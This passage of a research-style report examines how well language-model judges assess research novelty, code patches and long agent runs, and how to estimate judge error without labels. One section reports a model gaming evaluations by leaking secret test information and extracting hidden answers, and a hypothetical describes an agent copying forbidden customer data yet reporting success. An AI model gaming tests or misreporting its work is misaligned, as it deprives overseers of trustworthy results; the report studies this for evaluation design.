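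In a second test, Sternlicht and colleagues replaced the less novel papers with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was over a year old, and it had one attempt at each idea, given only the name of a research area. They assumed that each of these ideas was less novel than the human idea paired with it. To check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of each idea. The professor chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the best judge had got wrong.

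Both tests should be easy, since the ideas come from opposite extremes. The best judge did well when it saw one idea at a time, but the other judges were less accurate and reacted unpredictably to changes in the instructions.

| Judge | Standard prompt | No warning about trivial combinations | No definition of novelty | Five related abstracts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 67.6 |
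| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 | 72.5 |

*Macro-F1 scores from Sternlicht and colleagues' test with human and model-written ideas. The measure averages a judge's success at recognising novel and non-novel ideas, and 100 is perfect.*

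Comparisons between two ideas were even less stable. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. Switching from the first prompt to the second cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50 per cent, and changed its verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. Even if some of the labels are wrong, two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. When judges compared two systems that generate ideas, rewording the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and changed the stronger system's share of wins by as much as 29 points. A developer without labels would not know which wording to trust.

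More computation did not solve the problem, and some judges did better with less reasoning. Even with unlimited literature searches, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 at ten times the cost. Two purpose-built novelty checkers scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt.

In these tests the errors varied with the prompt. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, looked for a consistent bias towards ideas written by models. They worked with research questions, which say what to study but not how. From 746 computer science papers, they reconstructed 1,434 questions that the papers had set out to answer. Six language models each read the earlier work behind a question and wrote five questions of their own. In a sample of 50 cases, two specialists and two LLM judges compared a published paper's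 question with GPT-5.5's best question and said which was less obvious.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| Second expert | 38 | 56 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52 | 18 | 30 |

*Percentages of the 50 cases in Sinhahajari and colleagues' expert study.*

The scoring method inflated the LLM judges' apparent preference for GPT-5.5's questions. The judges scored all five of its questions alongside the published one, and GPT-5.5 won if any of the five scored higher. A judge that ranked the six questions at random would put one of GPT-5.5's at the top 83 per cent of the time, so Gemini's 82 per cent could come from noise rather than a preference for model-written questions. Either way, the LLM judges did not detect what the experts saw. The experts agreed with each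 other in 60 per cent of cases, but with the LLM judges in only 22 to 40 per cent.

The experts explained that many of the generated questions were narrow, often just a small change to one of the background papers. Gemini could detect this when asked directly. On a 0-to-3 scale of how closely a question is tied to its source, the least tied of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.35, and the published questions averaged 0.47. But Gemini apparently gave narrowness little weight when it judged novelty, so a rubric with a separate criterion for narrowness might help. Measuring text similarity would not help, since the published questions were closer in wording and meaning to the background papers than the generated ones.

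### Citations as a substitute for expert judgment

Millions of citations record which papers other researchers found worth mentioning. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to make 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same field and period, one of which had significantly more citations. The judge saw only the titles, abstracts and publication dates, and had to choose the same paper in both presentation orders.

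Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. The trained model scored 83.1 per cent on 904 pairs from 2025, later than any it was trained on. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without this training, though its pretraining data may have included some of those papers or discussion of them.

Citation impact is an imperfect proxy for scientific value. Liu and Zhai (2026) describe citation counts and review scores as noisy, confounded signals of novelty in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*. Matching papers by field and year removes some of the distortion, but a paper on a battery alloy that hundreds of groups are studying will still tend to get more citations than an equally good paper on the steel in old bridges published the same year. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge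 correctly favours a paper on an optimisation method because such methods stay useful for longer than ways of producing training data. This reasoning is a sensible way to predict citations, but it does not address whether the method is new or works.

Tong and colleagues also used their judge as a reward for a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy wrote several ideas at a time, and each idea's reward was the share of the others it beat. After training, its ideas won more comparisons against the original model's ideas, but other models judged those comparisons. Nobody has had the chance to cite the ideas yet, so the policy may have learned what looks citable in an abstract.

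A judge of impact and a judge of originality can disagree about the same work. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research proposals on topics the US National Science Foundation had funded. They compared each proposal with one GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the funded project's description and results. GPT-5.1 judged the trained model's proposal more original 68.7 per cent of the time, but Tong and colleagues' citation judge predicted higher impact for it only 33.2 per cent of the time.

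The originality figure may be too favourable, because training had rewarded the model for distance from earlier work. On impact, two people who checked a sample of proposals agreed with the citation judge on 76.7 per cent of them and with each other on 80 per cent. They were also guessing about the future, so their agreement doesn't confirm the predictions.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they asked judges to do and in whose judgment they treated as correct.

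| Study | What the judge did | Reference judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Wrote comments on 124 papers | GPT-5.5 and former editors | Better than paid experts |
| Baumann and colleagues | Scored 60 papers | Conference reviewers' scores | Correlation of 0.15 |
| Artiles and colleagues | Compared 10 pairs of research reports | 50 people with relevant degrees | 68% agreement; 58% between people |
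| Bao and colleagues | Rated ideas for novelty and other qualities | Authors of the papers behind the ideas | Correlations of 0.35 at most |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Judged the novelty of abstracts | Conference reviewers' comments, plus an assumption about model-written ideas | Up to 92.5 out of 100, but unstable |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Compared research questions in 50 cases | Two experts | 22–40% agreement |
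| Tong and colleagues | Predicted which paper had more citations | Citation counts | 82.7% accuracy |

The percentages in the table also depend on how hard the cases were. Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in citations, and Sternlicht and colleagues took papers from the top and bottom of the conference's ratings. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study compared ideas that models had written about the same puzzle, and those ideas may have differed much less in quality. A judge could be right 83 per cent of the time on clear cases and barely beat guessing on close ones, so the percentages don't measure the same ability.

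Some of the gap may come from improvements in the models. Bao and colleagues used models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, while King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8. But the models' age can't explain all of it, because Sternlicht and colleagues found serious problems in GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on their test than the older Opus 4.6. A study could separate these explanations by having the same current models comment on a set of papers, score them and judge their novelty, and having the same experts assess all three. If the models matched the experts on comments but not on novelty, the difference would lie in the task.

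### Why past work is a weak guide to novelty

The same statistical mistakes recur across research, so a model trained on thousands of papers can recognise them in a new one. Novelty has no recurring form, so judging it requires determining whether anyone has had the idea before and whether its difference from earlier work is important. An idea can look unfamiliar because it is original, obscure or nonsensical.

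An experiment by Artiles and colleagues suggests how strongly a model's plausibility judgments depend on precedent. They broke papers about language models into reusable concepts and trained a small model on papers from before 2025 to score how plausibly concepts could appear together. The model ranked all 1.14 million possible combinations of three concepts, and the researchers checked the top 10,000 against papers from 2025.

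The model found 762 of the 2,424 combinations in those papers. Of the 1,013 combinations that had already appeared in earlier papers, it found 733, or 72 per cent. Of the 1,411 new ones, it found 29, or 2 per cent, while picking at random would have found about 12. When the researchers gave extra weight to combinations that existing authors seemed unlikely to think of, the model found 40 new ones, but the total it found fell to 453. A model that rewards plausibility alone will therefore tend to favour work that resembles what people have already done.

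Giving a judge the relevant literature can lead it to dismiss novel ideas or accept unoriginal ones. In one of Sternlicht and colleagues' cases, a judge agreed with the reviewers that combining two concepts was novel. After reading papers that covered each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a simple combination of existing parts. In another case, the judge correctly identified an idea as an unoriginal mixture of known components, then reversed its verdict because the retrieved abstracts did not contain that exact mixture. Finding an earlier version of an idea settles the question, but failing to find one in five abstracts is weak evidence that none exists.

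Scientists often don't publish failed experiments, and Bao and colleagues argue that models therefore learn little about what doesn't work. Every model they tested proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than scientists do. Several laboratories might, for example, have tested an explanation of why the alloy weakens and dropped it without publishing. A judge that knew only the published record would call the explanation new, while an experienced metallurgist might remember hearing about the failures.

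### What later outcomes can settle

Trying an idea out can overturn experts' first impressions. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes two linked studies. In the first, by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, more than 100 researchers in language technology took part in a blind comparison and rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, though less feasible. In the follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the AI ideas then scored significantly lower than the human ones, so a judge that perfectly matched the experts' first ratings would have repeated their mistake.

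Artiles and colleagues' results may show the same problem. People rated the quality of ideas built from randomly chosen concepts at 3.75 on average, compared with 4.03 when Claude chose the concepts and 3.68 when Gemini did. One model wrote up all the ideas, so its fluent prose may have hidden the random selection. After the automated system tried out the ideas, GPT-5.5 ranked the reports based on random concepts well below the rest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only ten ideas per method and a model did the final ranking.

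Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study to see if the result holds, can test whether a claim is true. But like a proof checker, it can't show that the claim was new or worth making. A cautious, widely accepted claim is more likely to replicate than a bold one, so a developer who rewarded a judge only for picking results that replicate would teach it to favor safe research.

A single failed idea is weak evidence against a judge. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 ambitious ideas a 10 per cent chance of working. If 12 work, the judge's probabilities look reasonable, even though 88 failed. If none works, the judge was almost certainly too optimistic, assuming the ideas succeed or fail independently. Outcomes over many ideas can therefore test a judge's probabilities, but whether a 10 per cent chance of a major discovery is worth the cost depends on values and budgets.

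Citations can show whether a paper influenced later work, but researchers also cite papers to criticise them, and an important result can go unnoticed for years. An idea that nobody pursues gets no citations, whatever its merits. This becomes a problem once a judge helps decide which ideas receive funding. The ideas it rejects never produce results that could show the rejection was wrong, and the ideas it favours collect citations partly because they were funded. A funder could estimate how often the judge wrongly rejects ideas by also funding a random sample of the rejected ones.

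The other obstacle is that it takes years to see which research directions become productive, which is why Artiles and colleagues call their one-year test an early proxy. By the time the outcomes are known, developers will have replaced the judge. They can get a quicker answer by testing a judge on older ideas whose outcomes are known, provided that it did not learn those outcomes in training. For their main experiments, Sternlicht and colleagues chose judges whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission deadline, which was about two months before the reviews became public. For an outcome that takes ten years to appear, the same precaution would require a judge whose training data ended at least ten years ago.

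## Judging long agent runs and unfamiliar code

Tests of a software patch give a result in minutes, and an agent's run usually leaves a log of every action. A judge of code or agent runs therefore has far more evidence than a judge of research ideas, but it can still miss things that determine whether the work is acceptable.

Some of the difficulty is length. A run can have thousands of steps, and the only sign of a serious mistake may be one line in the log. An agent's actions also have effects outside the text, such as a refund paid or a file deleted, and the log may record the command without its consequences. Two runs can end in the same state although one of them broke the rules on the way. In code, a patch can do exactly what the task asks and still violate conventions that only the maintainers know. (Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a project.)

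Tests and models have to do most of the judging, because people can rarely check everything. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one early tester used the model to finish a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 1,700 hours, or more than 42 working weeks, to read the result once.

### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, compared automatic tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as is, because it lacked its own tests, broke formatting rules or had other quality problems. The exact rates matter little today because there were so few tasks and the model is now very old.

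METR later looked at SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports in which a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches for poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Maintainers also reject many human patches, so the rejection rate for AI patches needs a human baseline. If maintainers would reject 30 per cent of human patches that pass the same tests, the gap to explain is 20 percentage points.

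The gap can also change which model looks better. Suppose model A passes the tests on 80 tasks out of 100 and maintainers would accept half of those patches, while model B passes on 70 and maintainers would accept 70 per cent. A leads by ten tasks on the benchmark, but B produces 49 usable patches to A's 40.

An LLM judge could close part of this gap if it had the project's style guide and past reviews. If it could also search the code, it could notice when a new function duplicates an old one. This should work best for popular languages and well-documented projects. For the bank with its own programming language, the underlying model has probably seen no similar code, and some conventions may be unwritten. Past reviews would help, since each accepted or rejected patch records a judgment. But engineers tend to comment on mistakes, so they would rarely mention a convention that everyone at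 the bank follows.

### One run, three verdicts

Suppose the bank asks an agent to fix its rounding error. Three of the program's 200 tests fail. The agent can't reproduce the error with the made-up accounts on the test machine, so at step 14 of 40 it copies real customer accounts there, which the bank's written rules forbid. It finds the cause, writes its own rounding function, deletes the copied accounts and reports that the error is gone. All 200 tests now pass.

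| Judge | What it examines | Copied accounts | New rounding function | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome judge | The request, test results and final report | Misses | Misses | Full marks |
| Step judge | All 40 steps, checked against the written rules | Finds | Misses | Fails step 14 |
| Maintainer | The patch | Misses | Finds | Rejects the patch |

The maintainer rejects the patch because every program is supposed to call the one rounding routine the bank's auditors have approved. This requirement isn't documented, so the step judge would have passed a run that produced the same patch without touching customer data. If the patch had called the approved routine, the maintainer would have accepted it without learning about the copied accounts.

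The developer still has to turn the step judge's verdicts into a score for the run. If the score is the average over steps, a 40-step run with one violation gets 39/40, or 0.975, nearly as good as a clean run. In a run of 2,000 steps, the same violation would lower the score by only 0.0005. Failing the whole run if any step fails avoids this, but false alarms then fail more clean runs as runs get longer. A judge that wrongly flags one innocent step in 1,000 will fail about 4 per cent of clean 40-step runs and 86 per cent of clean 2,000-step runs (1 − 0.999^2000), assuming its errors are independent. A judge of long runs needs an extremely low false-alarm rate per step, or a second check on whatever it flags.

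Suppose a second attempt follows the rules, calls the approved routine and leaves one test failing. A policy trained only on whether all the tests pass would learn to prefer the first attempt.

### What an outcome judge misses

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much a judge loses by seeing only the request and the final reply. The test used a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. A script first handled each case correctly. Mohammadi then planted one fault at a known step and reran the rest of the script, so the environment produced every later response. In one kind of fault, the agent pays a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. If the customer is eligible for a full refund, the amount paid and the reply are the same as in the correct run.

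The set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Mohammadi's main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge flags faulty runs minus how often it flags the clean runs they came from. A judge that flags 60 per cent of both scores zero, because it can't tell them apart.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
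| Eight fixed rules | 66.7 | 0 | 60.2 |
| 14 billion parameters, request and reply only | 61.3 | 33 | 16.3 |
| The same model, told to check each step | 85.7 | 0 | 82.9 |
| Majority of three verdicts from that step judge | 84.3 | 1 | 81.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, told to check each step | 99.0 | 100 | −1.2 |

*Percentages, with paired discrimination in percentage points, from Mohammadi's experiment. Paired discrimination covers the 251 faults whose clean counterpart was also in the set.*

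Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged. The outcome judge flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of those runs, depending on the kind of fault. These rates don't show that it detected the faults, because it read exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one and flagged both equally often. Similarly, the smaller step judge flagged 99 per cent of the faults because it flagged nearly everything.

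The larger step judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. Part of the improvement came from its instructions. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults was 69 points, compared with 100 when it had to check each step.

But the step judge was bad at checking the final reply. One kind of fault added an invented promise to the customer. The judge caught one of the four invented promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A developer could ask separately whether the log supports each statement in the final reply, though Mohammadi's results don't show how well that would work.

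A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent. If one run in 20 is faulty, only 55 per cent of the runs flagged by a judge with that rate would be faulty. For the outcome judge, that share would be 9 per cent.

Fixed rules are inexpensive to run and consistent, but they cover only what their author thought of. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four of the six kinds and none of the other two. An added rule that tools must be used in the expected order caught all 50 cases of one of the missed kinds without flagging a clean run. On runs by a real agent, though, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original rules had passed, presumably because the agent often did the job acceptably in an order that the script never used.

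The runs were short and scripted, and the 14-billion-parameter model is old, so a current model would probably do better. But the result for unchanged replies doesn't depend on the model, because no judge can tell two runs apart if everything it sees is the same.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' runs in the retail part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 (8 per cent) broke at least one of five rules about tool use. The researchers confirmed the violations in the original logs. They checked only five rules, so the share of successful runs with some kind of violation could be higher.

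Judges of computer use have a similar weakness. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests them on subtly different pairs of long runs in ordinary applications. It reports that a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook the one action that makes the run unacceptable. Letting a judge go back through the screenshots and actions was not enough to prevent this. The judges also had only screenshots and action logs, not the full state of the applications, so even a careful judge could miss a setting changed off screen.

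### Planted faults and natural ones

Planting a fault gives researchers an exact label without asking anyone for a judgment. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses this method to test how judges compare runs. It damages a correct run in one of nine ways, such as cutting it off halfway, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. One version only adds needless steps, to detect judges that favour longer runs.

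But planted faults may not look like the mistakes agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, whose fine-tuned judges had learned to spot a boundary in the text, also examined this. On a benchmark where the task is to raise an alarm at the turn where a run first goes wrong, it compared LLM judges with simple classifiers. One of these classifiers gets only the words of the current turn, so it can't check them against anything earlier.

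| Method | All 163 errors | 55 natural errors | 108 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 54.5 | 63.9 |
| Classifier on the words of the current turn | 50.3 | 20.0 | 65.7 |
| Classifier on a model's internal representations | 62.0 | 30.9 | 77.8 |

*Percentage of errors located at the right turn.*

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier tie overall, but only because about two thirds of the errors were planted. With equal numbers of planted and natural errors, GPT-4.1 would lead by 51.3 per cent to 42.9. The classifier on internal representations leads DeepSeek V4 Pro only when planted errors make up more than 63 per cent of the set. The type of task confounds the comparison between planted and natural errors, because all the coding errors were planted and most of the natural errors came from other agent tasks. On those other tasks alone, the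 gap between planted and natural errors is much smaller for both classifiers, and with so few cases it could be chance.

The scoring rule can also hide differences between judges. On another benchmark, the judge has to name the faulty agents in a group. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0. When only exactly right answers counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent.

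Mohammadi's pairing protects against one of these problems, because a judge gets no credit for flagging clean runs, but it doesn't remove clues left by planting the faults. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the reply still gave the correct refund although the agent had paid a different amount. A step judge could notice this mismatch, but Mohammadi found that a real agent's replies stated the amount it had refunded.

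### Judging a step before the run is over

A judge can assess an action when it happens or wait to see its results. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compared the two on 167 runs containing 2,849 actions. Judges first scored each action using only what came before it, then rescored it as they saw more of the run. Once they had seen the full run, actions had moved an average of 3.30 places from their original ranking, which is substantial because the runs average 17 actions.

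In one run, the agent had to heat a mug before putting it away. Without seeing what followed, the judge scored putting the mug down too early at 0.79, but going to the microwave at only 0.23 and opening it at 0.20. Its scores for the microwave steps rose as it saw more of the run. Hindsight helped here because the judge had not identified those steps as necessary for heating the mug.

Seeing the whole run can change a judge's ranking without improving it. At the bank, copying the customer accounts led directly to the cause of the rounding error, so a judge that sees the whole run may give the copying more credit, even though it was wrong regardless of the result. The judge can use later steps as evidence of whether an action was useful, but should usually decide whether it was permitted from what the agent knew at the time.

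Judging a run only at the end also means that nobody can step in while it is failing. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to predict at each step whether a run would fail. They set it to raise false alarms on about 10 per cent of successful runs, and on average it flagged between 56 and 93 per cent of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted as a judge and tested on a sample of 200 partial runs, was much worse than the network at predicting failure within the next three steps. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.45 and 0.40 on two benchmarks and about 0.1 on the other two.

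The network was trained on each benchmark's final verdict, without labels for individual steps, so such a monitor is cheap to build for a new kind of task with a good verifier. But this also means it learned to predict failure as the benchmark defines it. The 21 rule-breaking runs count as successes in its training, so on a task where breaking a rule makes success more likely, the monitor could treat the violation as a sign of success.

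### When the agent attacks the test

An agent can also get a passing result by exploiting the verifier. METR (2026) saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

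METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. Suppose a model passes 60 tasks out of 100 and cheats on 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 45 per cent if it counts as failure, and 53 per cent (45 out of 85) if the evaluator drops those tasks. None of these is simply right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, and dropping the tasks may overstate it if models cheat most when they are stuck.

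All three figures are accurate only if the evaluator caught every case. METR also thinks that the cheating rate can depend on the instructions in its setup as well as on the model. For a developer, the bigger danger is in training, where an undetected cheat gets the same reward as honest work and the model may learn to please its grader in general.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's evaluations now cover both work that a program can score and work that needs a person's judgment, which allows a rough comparison. For the first kind, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent. The original tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Most took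 people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

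The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Even with a perfect verifier, the horizons depend on estimates of human times. They could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates had a consistent error as large as the usual differences between people. If the same held for the new tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

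METR needed human graders for the open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments, as in LMCA, and did worse than people.

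Models are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rates the newest, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A borderline pass is a weaker standard than a researcher wanting to use the result, so a model can meet it without having produced anything useful. A count of useful evaluations would therefore show no progress over the year, whereas the graded scale shows a clear change. Developers who ask judges only for a yes or no on hard work could miss such progress.

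The graders all work at METR, which has its own ideas of a good evaluation, so their grades are open to the same objection as the LMCA ratings. METR could mix in evaluations designed by colleagues, without telling the graders which were which, to measure how often they find a person's design useful. If they found only one in five useful, a run of failures by models would be less striking.

METR's earlier tests suggest how agents can go wrong in open-ended work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A verifier would have trouble catching these errors, because someone has to choose what the verifier measures before it can run. If the agent makes that choice, it can do well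 on its own measure and still answer the wrong question.

By September, METR's tests of another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) also ran LMCA and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest has a clear measure of success, but judging a research report requires a reader who can tell whether the agent looked into the right things.

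The difference affects how firmly METR can state its conclusions. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of Mythos 5.2's result in the training contest and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has seen its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about what this means. Real tasks may be harder, their instructions may leave more out, or employees may apply standards that the tests don't cover. To separate these explanations, researchers could write tests for a sample of the employees' tasks and have the same employees judge the results. If most of the work they rejected also failed the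 tests, the tasks were probably just harder. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

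## Estimating a judge's errors without labels

Before anyone has graded work in a new domain, a developer can look for signs that a judge is unreliable. Two judges may disagree, a judge may report low confidence, or its verdict may flip when the developer swaps the order of the answers. These signals are easy to collect and often reveal errors, but using them to estimate how often a judge is wrong requires assumptions about its mistakes that language models often violate.

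### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose several judges compare the same pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair really is better. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, and each judge errs equally often whichever answer is better, then

a12 = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2),

where a12 is the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree, and p1 and p2 are their accuracies. This rearranges to

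(2a12 − 1) = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1).

A developer can measure a12 without any labels. Two judges give only one equation for two unknowns, so the developer needs a third judge, which makes three equations for three unknowns. If every pair of judges agrees 68 per cent of the time, and the judges are equally accurate, the left side is 0.36, so 2p − 1 is 0.6 and each judge is 80 per cent accurate. The method also works for judges who aren't equally accurate. For example, agreement rates of 74, 66 and 62 per cent imply accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Judges who were each 20 per cent accurate would also agree 68 per cent of the time, so the developer has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

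Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used agreement rates to estimate classifiers' accuracies to within a few percentage points on two real datasets. One dataset came from a system that sorted noun phrases into categories, with some classifiers using spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city) and others using surrounding words, such as "mayor of". Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, used a similar product structure to handle larger groups of classifiers.

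Spelling and context are different kinds of evidence, so they will often mislead on different phrases. But LLM judges all read the same text and learned from much of the same material. Suppose three judges are each 80 per cent accurate, but any two are wrong together on 15 per cent of pairs instead of the 4 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Any two then agree 90 per cent of the time, and the formula estimates their accuracy at about 95 per cent. It would give the same estimate for judges that are only 60 per cent accurate and wrong together on 35 per cent of pairs.

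Platanios and colleagues also tried to allow for shared errors. Three judges give four observable agreement rates (one for each pair and one for all three) but seven unknown error rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. Their method picks the solution in which errors are closest to independent. This is a sensible default for spelling and context, but it is doubtful that LLM judges' errors are close to independent.

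Disagreement between judges sets a minimum for their combined error rate. When two judges disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 per cent of pairs, their error rates add up to at least 30 per cent, so their average accuracy is at most 85 per cent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of logic to build alarms that can prove that at least one judge falls short of a required accuracy, but not which one. Agreement can't prove that the judges meet the requirement, because they may be making the same mistakes. The proof also needs a right answer to exist, so it doesn't apply to two judges that disagree over utilitarianism.

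### How often judges share their mistakes

Researchers can measure shared errors wherever they have labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

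k / (1 + (k − 1) × c),

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset c was 0.39, so nine judges gave about 2.2 effective votes, and no number of judges with that correlation could give more than 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of those. Had they voted independently, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

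Kohli also tried methods that give more weight to reliable judges. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

The best current models make fewer mistakes, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that they share a larger proportion of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91 to 93 per cent accurate on a sample from RewardBench, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These results can be used to calculate the estimate a developer without labels would have got from the agreement formula.

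| Judges | Dataset | Error correlation | Measured accuracy | Accuracy implied by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | RewardBench | 0.20 | 66 | 77 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.29 | 65 | 80 |
| Three Gemini models | RewardBench | 0.42 | 87 | 93 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.32 | 65 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 92 | 97 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 71 | 91 |

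*Accuracies in per cent. The last column applies the formula to the accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues report, treating the judges in each group as equally accurate.*

The implied accuracy is too high in every row, and for each group it is further off on the dataset where the judges are less accurate. The last group's accuracy was 21 points lower on the safety data than on RewardBench, but its implied accuracy was only 6 points lower. Some of the apparent errors on the safety data may reflect questionable labels, since people can disagree about which of two answers is safer. Even so, a developer using the formula would have had little warning that the judges agreed with people much less often on that data.

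Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when their designs and providers differed.

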